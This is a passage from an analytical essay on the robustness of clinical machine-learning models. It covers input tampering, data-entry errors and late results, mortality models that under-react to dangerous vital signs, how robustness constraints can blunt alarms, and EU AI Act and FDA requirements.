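A surgical trainee has an obvious motive to tamper with motion data if someone else uses a score based on it to decide their certification, but they would need access to the recording. A trainee who can edit the recording on a training programme's server can probably also edit the score stored with it, or replace the whole recording with an expert's. Both are easier than computing a perturbation that keeps 76 variables consistent with one another. For a supervisor who wants to hold a trainee back, writing a bad assessment is even easier.

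A subtle alteration becomes useful if the trainee sends the recording to an outside examining body that calculates the score itself and checks for copied files. The trainee would then control only the input, like a doctor who submits an insurance claim. The examining body could prevent such tampering by collecting recordings directly from the robot.

Slee's problem applies here too. All eight operators in JIGSAWS are right-handed, so a network trained on their data might underrate a left-handed trainee. Suppose such a trainee mirrors the recording before submitting it, so that the left hand appears as the right, and the score rises. The trainee has tampered with the data, perhaps to get a fairer rating. No one can tell from the altered file alone whether the new rating is fairer, but an expert who watches the video could. Letting trainees appeal to a human rater would give honest ones an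 alternative to tampering.

### Typing errors, loose sensors and late results

Unintentional errors happen in every hospital, and attack experiments are a poor guide to the damage those errors do. Finlayson and colleagues stress that the pattern an attack adds to an image would almost never arise by chance. An attack shows how far the output can move in the worst case, but the average effect of errors depends on which mistakes people and machines actually make.

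In a linear risk score, the worst case depends on the sum of the absolute weights. Independent random errors with standard deviation ε typically change the logit by

ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

where the w's are the weights. Two models can therefore have the same worst case and very different typical errors. Take one model with 912 weights of 0.05, and another with four weights of 11.4 and 908 weights of zero. The absolute weights add up to 45.6 in both, so an attacker who shifts every input by 0.02 can move either logit by 0.912. Random errors of the same size typically move the first model's logit by 0.03 and the second's by 0.46, about fifteen times as much. A test that used only attacks would rate the two models as equally fragile.

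Real errors are often not independent. A badly calibrated sensor might overstate every heart rate by 0.02 of the range for 48 hours. If the first model has a positive weight on all 48 readings, the errors together raise the logit by 0.048, compared with a change of about 0.007 for independent errors in the same cells. Typing errors usually affect one cell, but they can be far larger than any limit an experiment sets, as when a misplaced decimal point multiplies a value by ten.

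A late result can mislead a model even when every entry is correct. The imaginary patient with lactate results of 2.0, 2.4 and 4.6 had the last blood sample taken at hour 41. If the laboratory reports that result after hour 48, a model that runs at hour 48 has only the first two. Software that repeats the last known value fills the final hours with 2.4, and software that uses the patient's mean fills the gaps with 2.2, so the patient looks stable either way. Tests on old records can miss this problem if the dataset lists each result under the time the sample was taken instead of the time staff could first read the result.

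Missing values can have the same effect. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, filled gaps in intensive-care records by the same rule as Harutyunyan and colleagues. If a sensor comes loose just before a patient's oxygen level falls, the rule carries the last good reading forward. The data also mark the value as missing, but this helps only if the model has learned when such a gap is a bad sign.

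None of the studies of mortality models described so far measured how often realistic mistakes of these kinds change a prediction. The nearest evidence is the kidney study in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, where removing some blood tests and shifting the time of day reversed decisions. A hospital could measure the effect more directly with its audit log, which shows where staff corrected wrong entries. It could run the model on each record as it stood before and after the correction and count the predictions that change. The count would leave out errors that nobody noticed.

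### Models that react too little

A model can also fail by hardly changing its output when it should. Ordinary test data may not reveal this, since it contains few patients with extreme values. Pias and colleagues therefore made test cases by taking the records of intensive-care patients who had survived with healthy vital signs and changing one or more of those signs to dangerous levels. The signs were systolic and diastolic blood pressure, blood glucose, breathing rate, heart rate and body temperature.

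The researchers produced 177,507 test cases for models that predict death in hospital, including 970 with altered scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's consciousness from eye, speech and movement responses. For another 12 cases, they followed the model's gradient to make a healthy patient's record worsen over 48 hours. This resembles a gradient attack, except that the changes were large and two doctors confirmed that patients with the resulting records would be at high risk.

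The table gives the share of dangerous cases that three models trained on MIMIC-III recognised. The channel-wise LSTM processes each variable separately before combining them.

| Test cases | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign at a dangerous level | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs at dangerous levels | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Vital signs that worsen over time | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

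The LSTM's lead in the last row is expected, because those cases were generated from its own gradients and so contain the changes to which it is most sensitive.

Pias and colleagues report that the mortality models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries, a figure based on generated cases rather than real patients. The nearly 177,000 cases made by setting vital signs directly all come from five patients' records, so they contain much less independent information than the same number of patients would. The labels are also uncertain. Doctors reviewed 18 cases, and the researchers labelled the rest from ranges in the medical literature, counting any case in which values stayed at dangerous levels as a death. But a patient whose only abnormality is two days of high blood glucose will often survive, so a model that gives a low risk of death may be right.

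The direction of the predictions is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on those labels. When all six vital signs rose to dangerous levels, logistic regression lowered its estimate of the risk in every case. A linear model can't treat both very low and very high values of a variable as dangerous, and 13 of this model's 17 variables had negative weights. It had learned to associate low temperature with higher risk, so a high fever lowered its estimate. The LSTM raised its estimate in only about two-thirds of these cases, while the channel-wise LSTM did so in over 90%.

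The coma scores show a similar inconsistency. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of 0.01 for a patient who opened both eyes and spoke normally but did not move at all, and a risk of 0.58 for a patient with the same eye and speech scores but a better movement score. Full speech with no movement is unusual after a brain injury, so the training data may contain few examples of it. That would explain the error, but it is still unacceptable for the model to rate the less responsive patient as so much safer.

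Adding artificial examples of deaths to the training data or giving deaths extra weight brought little improvement. A transformer reacted more strongly than the LSTM to several dangerous values, but it still failed to recognise very slow breathing and high fever. The Epic Sepsis Model also missed two-thirds of real patients with sepsis in a Michigan study, although that study did not test how the model reacts to changes in vital signs.

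### How robustness can silence an alarm

Pias and colleagues warn that making a model more robust could make it respond even less to changes in a patient's condition. A common measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far the logit z can move for a change of a given size:

|z(x′) − z(x)| ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖₂

Suppose a hospital wants to rule out false alarms caused by changing 27 cells by up to 0.15 each, the upper limit in the attack by Sun and colleagues. The largest such change has an L2 size of 0.15 × √27, or about 0.78. If the alarm threshold is a 22% risk, a patient with a 10% risk has a logit 0.93 below the threshold's logit. The model's Lipschitz constant, L, must then stay below 0.93/0.78, or about 1.2.

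Suppose a patient with a predicted risk of 5% starts breathing much faster, and the rate stays 0.3 of its range higher for the last eight hours. This change has an L2 size of 0.3 × √8, or 0.85, so the robust model can raise the patient's logit by at most 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02. The predicted risk rises to no more than 13%, which is too low to trigger the alarm. A patient who deteriorates in several ways at once would change the input more and might still reach the threshold.

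Limiting a model's sensitivity to input changes dampens its response to changes caused by illness as well as by attacks, and a robustness certificate likewise covers both. Pias and colleagues did not train a robust model and measure its response, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown. A better design would limit sensitivity mainly where a change has no medical meaning, and require the predicted risk to rise when a vital sign moves into a dangerous range. Pias and colleagues also suggest applying medical rules before the model runs, so that a patient with obviously critical values triggers an alarm whatever the network predicts. They acknowledge that writing such rules for values that change over time takes a lot of work.

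Anyone who tests a defence for a mortality model should report both how often small, harmless changes reverse the model's predictions and how often the model detects that a patient is really getting worse.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers both attacks and accidents. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Where appropriate, their developers must also take measures against altered training data and against adversarial examples, which the article mentions by name. The article sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no test for under-reaction.

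These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's summary gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the date is 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists education among the fields in this group, so a motion-based score that decides whether a trainee passes would probably come under the Act eight months before a mortality model sold as a medical device.

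The duties for medical devices under the EU AI Act could still change. Machinery is exempt from direct application of the Act. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, written before the final text was available, medical devices did not receive this exemption and would probably have to comply with both the Act and existing device law. But according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the European Commission will be able to limit the Act's application where device law already contains similar requirements.

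Article 15 does not apply to several kinds of model. The Act exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, which covers most of the models in the attack experiments. Medical software counts as high-risk under the product rules only if device law requires an outside body to assess it. This excludes the lowest-risk devices and may also exclude models that a hospital builds for its own use. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

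Since 2023, US federal law has required makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses. They must also give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the software components. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that includes data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to consider. FDA guidance is a set of recommendations, so manufacturers may satisfy the law in other ways.

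American law excludes some programs that advise doctors from its definition of a medical device, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. A neural network that turns 912 numbers into a single risk would have difficulty meeting that condition. A score used only to train surgeons is probably not a device, because it does not diagnose or treat anyone. Software that processes insurance claims is not a device either, so the FDA's rules do not cover the models with the most evidence that people already shape their inputs.
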